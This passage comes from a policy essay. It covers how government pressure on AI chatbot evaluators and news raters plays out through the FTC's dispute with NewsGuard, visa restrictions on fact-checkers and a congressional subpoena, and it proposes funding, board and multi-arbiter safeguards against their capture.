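Salib thinks the order is milder than it sounds, because vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions, specifications or tests. On that reading, a model can lean any way its developer likes as long as the developer is open about it. But the order allows this only for neutrality, not for truth-seeking, and the memo leaves agencies to identify violations. A company that depends on federal contracts may therefore avoid answers that could annoy officials, even if no agency cancels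 a contract.

That fear has some basis. The administration cut Anthropic out of federal contracts in early 2026, and the underlying dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance. But Hall recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the decision partly by declaring that the military's AI "will not be woke".

Hall proposes that the government set ground rules and independent organisations judge the answers. He advises Forum AI, which would profit from this, but the proposal is sound if the agency setting the rules doesn't choose the evaluator or edit its questions. The rules would need to be precise. David Acosta, whose company audits AI systems, told Gross that a model should produce inaccurate or misleading information less than 5% of the time. All four chatbots in NewsBench would meet that standard if the agency measured the share of claims that were false, but all four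 would fail if it measured the share of answers with at least one false claim. An agency that hadn't chosen between these measures in advance could pick whichever gave the result it wanted.

Ferraro also expects companies to consider making one version for the government and another for everyone else. An evaluator would then have to test both, because a good score for the federal version would not apply to the public one.

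### Government action against raters

The FTC's dispute with NewsGuard is about the company's ratings of news sites, not the chatbot tests the company has run alone and with NPR. In May 2025 the commission demanded NewsGuard's records going back to 2018, including those on its methods, finances and customers. The commission was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to boycott certain publishers, using lists of sites supposedly unsafe for brands.

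NewsGuard gave the FTC 41,183 pages before asking it in January 2026 to withdraw its demand for records about NewsGuard's media ratings. NewsGuard sued in February, represented by the free-speech group FIRE (2026), which calls the ratings "quintessential journalistic activity". The FTC rejected NewsGuard's January request in March but dropped the demand on 16 April, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

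By then NewsGuard's main concern was the FTC's restrictions on advertising agencies, not the records. NewsGuard can still publish its ratings, but the largest agencies can hardly use them. In 2025 the FTC approved a merger of two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that the merged company made no agreements to direct advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. After comments from Newsmax and others, the commission extended the definition of viewpoints to include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and adherence to journalistic standards. A settlement in April 2026 imposed nearly the same condition on Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, except when an advertiser explicitly asks otherwise.

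Ferguson defends the commission in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He argues that the demand cannot have been punishment for NewsGuard's ratings, because 17 organisations faced similar demands and many of them had published nothing like those ratings. He adds that FTC staff had narrowed the demand and that NewsGuard had not changed what it published in the nine months since receiving it. He also notes that the Omnicom order applies to every ratings service and doesn't name NewsGuard.

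NewsGuard replies that Ferguson had made up his mind beforehand. In November 2024 he had accused it of leading boycotts to "censor the speech of conservative and independent media". NewsGuard said its legal costs were more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026 NewsGuard told the appeals court that the FTC was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden.

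Ferguson is right that competitors who agree to boycott a publisher may break antitrust law, and that accurate ratings would not excuse them. But the conditions go further by treating a judgment that a news report is false as a political viewpoint. Ferguson also wrote the decision on whether his own statements showed a retaliatory motive, so it carries less weight than a court's would.

The courts have not settled the matter. A federal judge refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, though it may ask again. An appeals panel questioned its lawyer about the harm on 6 October, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, but appears not to have ruled yet. Media Matters, which received a similar demand, did win an injunction in August 2025, and an appeals court left it in place that October, according to the U.S. Press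 Freedom Tracker (2025).

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor speech that American law protects. That December a State Department cable told consular officers to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use, had worked in fact-checking or content moderation, and to seek grounds for refusing those who had.

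Later that month Rubio barred five people from the country, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned X of penalties under European law, and Clare Melford, whose Global Disinformation Index rated news sites by disinformation risk. The government's case is much stronger for Breton, who had held public power over X, than for Melford, who published ratings that advertisers and platforms could ignore.

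A coalition of about 500 researchers and organisations, including fact-checkers, sued in March 2026. At a hearing in May, its lawyers argued that the government was punishing a viewpoint, and they disputed that the five had worked for foreign governments (Poynter, 2026). The government replied that the policy was aimed at people who help foreign governments censor Americans and that the coalition had suffered no injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al*. The government also relied on its broad powers over immigration and foreign affairs.

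On 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) that the policy probably violates the First Amendment. Some of the coalition's foreign members had already narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and the coalition had suspended its in-person events in the United States. In November the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition, still listed the case as ongoing in its own *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

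Congress can also pressure an arbiter. Boasberg describes how a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation, on the theory that its research amounted to censorship. Under pressure from the inquiry and private lawsuits, the observatory lost its funding and leadership and wound down.

An evaluator therefore has to plan for legal costs even if it expects to win. Legal costs equal to 28% of a $2 million annual budget would be $560,000, more than three months' spending. The evaluator should also be wary of earning most of its income from a few large intermediaries, since a regulator can cut off that income by settling with them.

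### Safeguards against capture

Having several donors protects an evaluator best when the donors want different things. A conservative foundation and a liberal one that each provide 20% of the budget can watch each other, whereas two AI companies may both prefer a lenient test. Donors should pay for a fixed period in advance. At $2 million a year, four years would cost $8 million, about a ninth of what METR raised in six months.

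The director should also serve a single fixed term, perhaps of six years, because someone who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides it. Only proven misconduct should be grounds for dismissal. A board that can rewrite these rules could still put pressure on the director, so any changes should take effect only after the current director has left.

Having both parties appoint members doesn't guarantee an arbiter's independence. By law, the FTC has five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. But President Trump dismissed its Democratic members in 2025, and when the commission rejected NewsGuard's petition, it had only two commissioners, both Republicans. Party leaders may also appoint loyalists who vote together and block anything that hurts their side.

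An evaluator could instead list nine qualified candidates for its board and let a group of nominators from each party strike off three. At least three would remain. This would exclude some able people with strong opinions, but they could still serve as raters or reviewers. The board should approve topics, budgets and methods but have no power over individual verdicts. Otherwise, three stubborn appointees could influence verdicts even if advertisers and ministers could not.

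An evaluator's right to publish needs practical protection as well as a contract. Before sending results to a company or donor for comment, the evaluator can deposit the answers and verdicts with a university library in another country, with instructions to release them on a set date. The company or donor could still withdraw its money, but could not suppress the findings. The deposit would have to exclude material the evaluator had agreed to keep confidential.

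Having several arbiters makes it less likely that a majority will be captured, although Evans and colleagues warned that more bodies create more chances of capture. If each of three arbiters independently has a 20% chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured rises to about 49%, but the chance of losing a majority falls to about 10%, and the chance of losing all three is under 1%. The benefit shrinks if all three depend on the same foundation or government, so at least one should be based abroad and not need American visas for its key staff.

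Readers can identify a captured arbiter only if other arbiters grade some of the same answers and all the scores are public. An AI company that could choose among three arbiters would advertise the most generous one's score, and arbiters that wanted its business would have a reason to grade more generously. A government agency or other large buyer can prevent this by naming the arbiters before the tests begin and requiring every vendor to publish the results from all of them.
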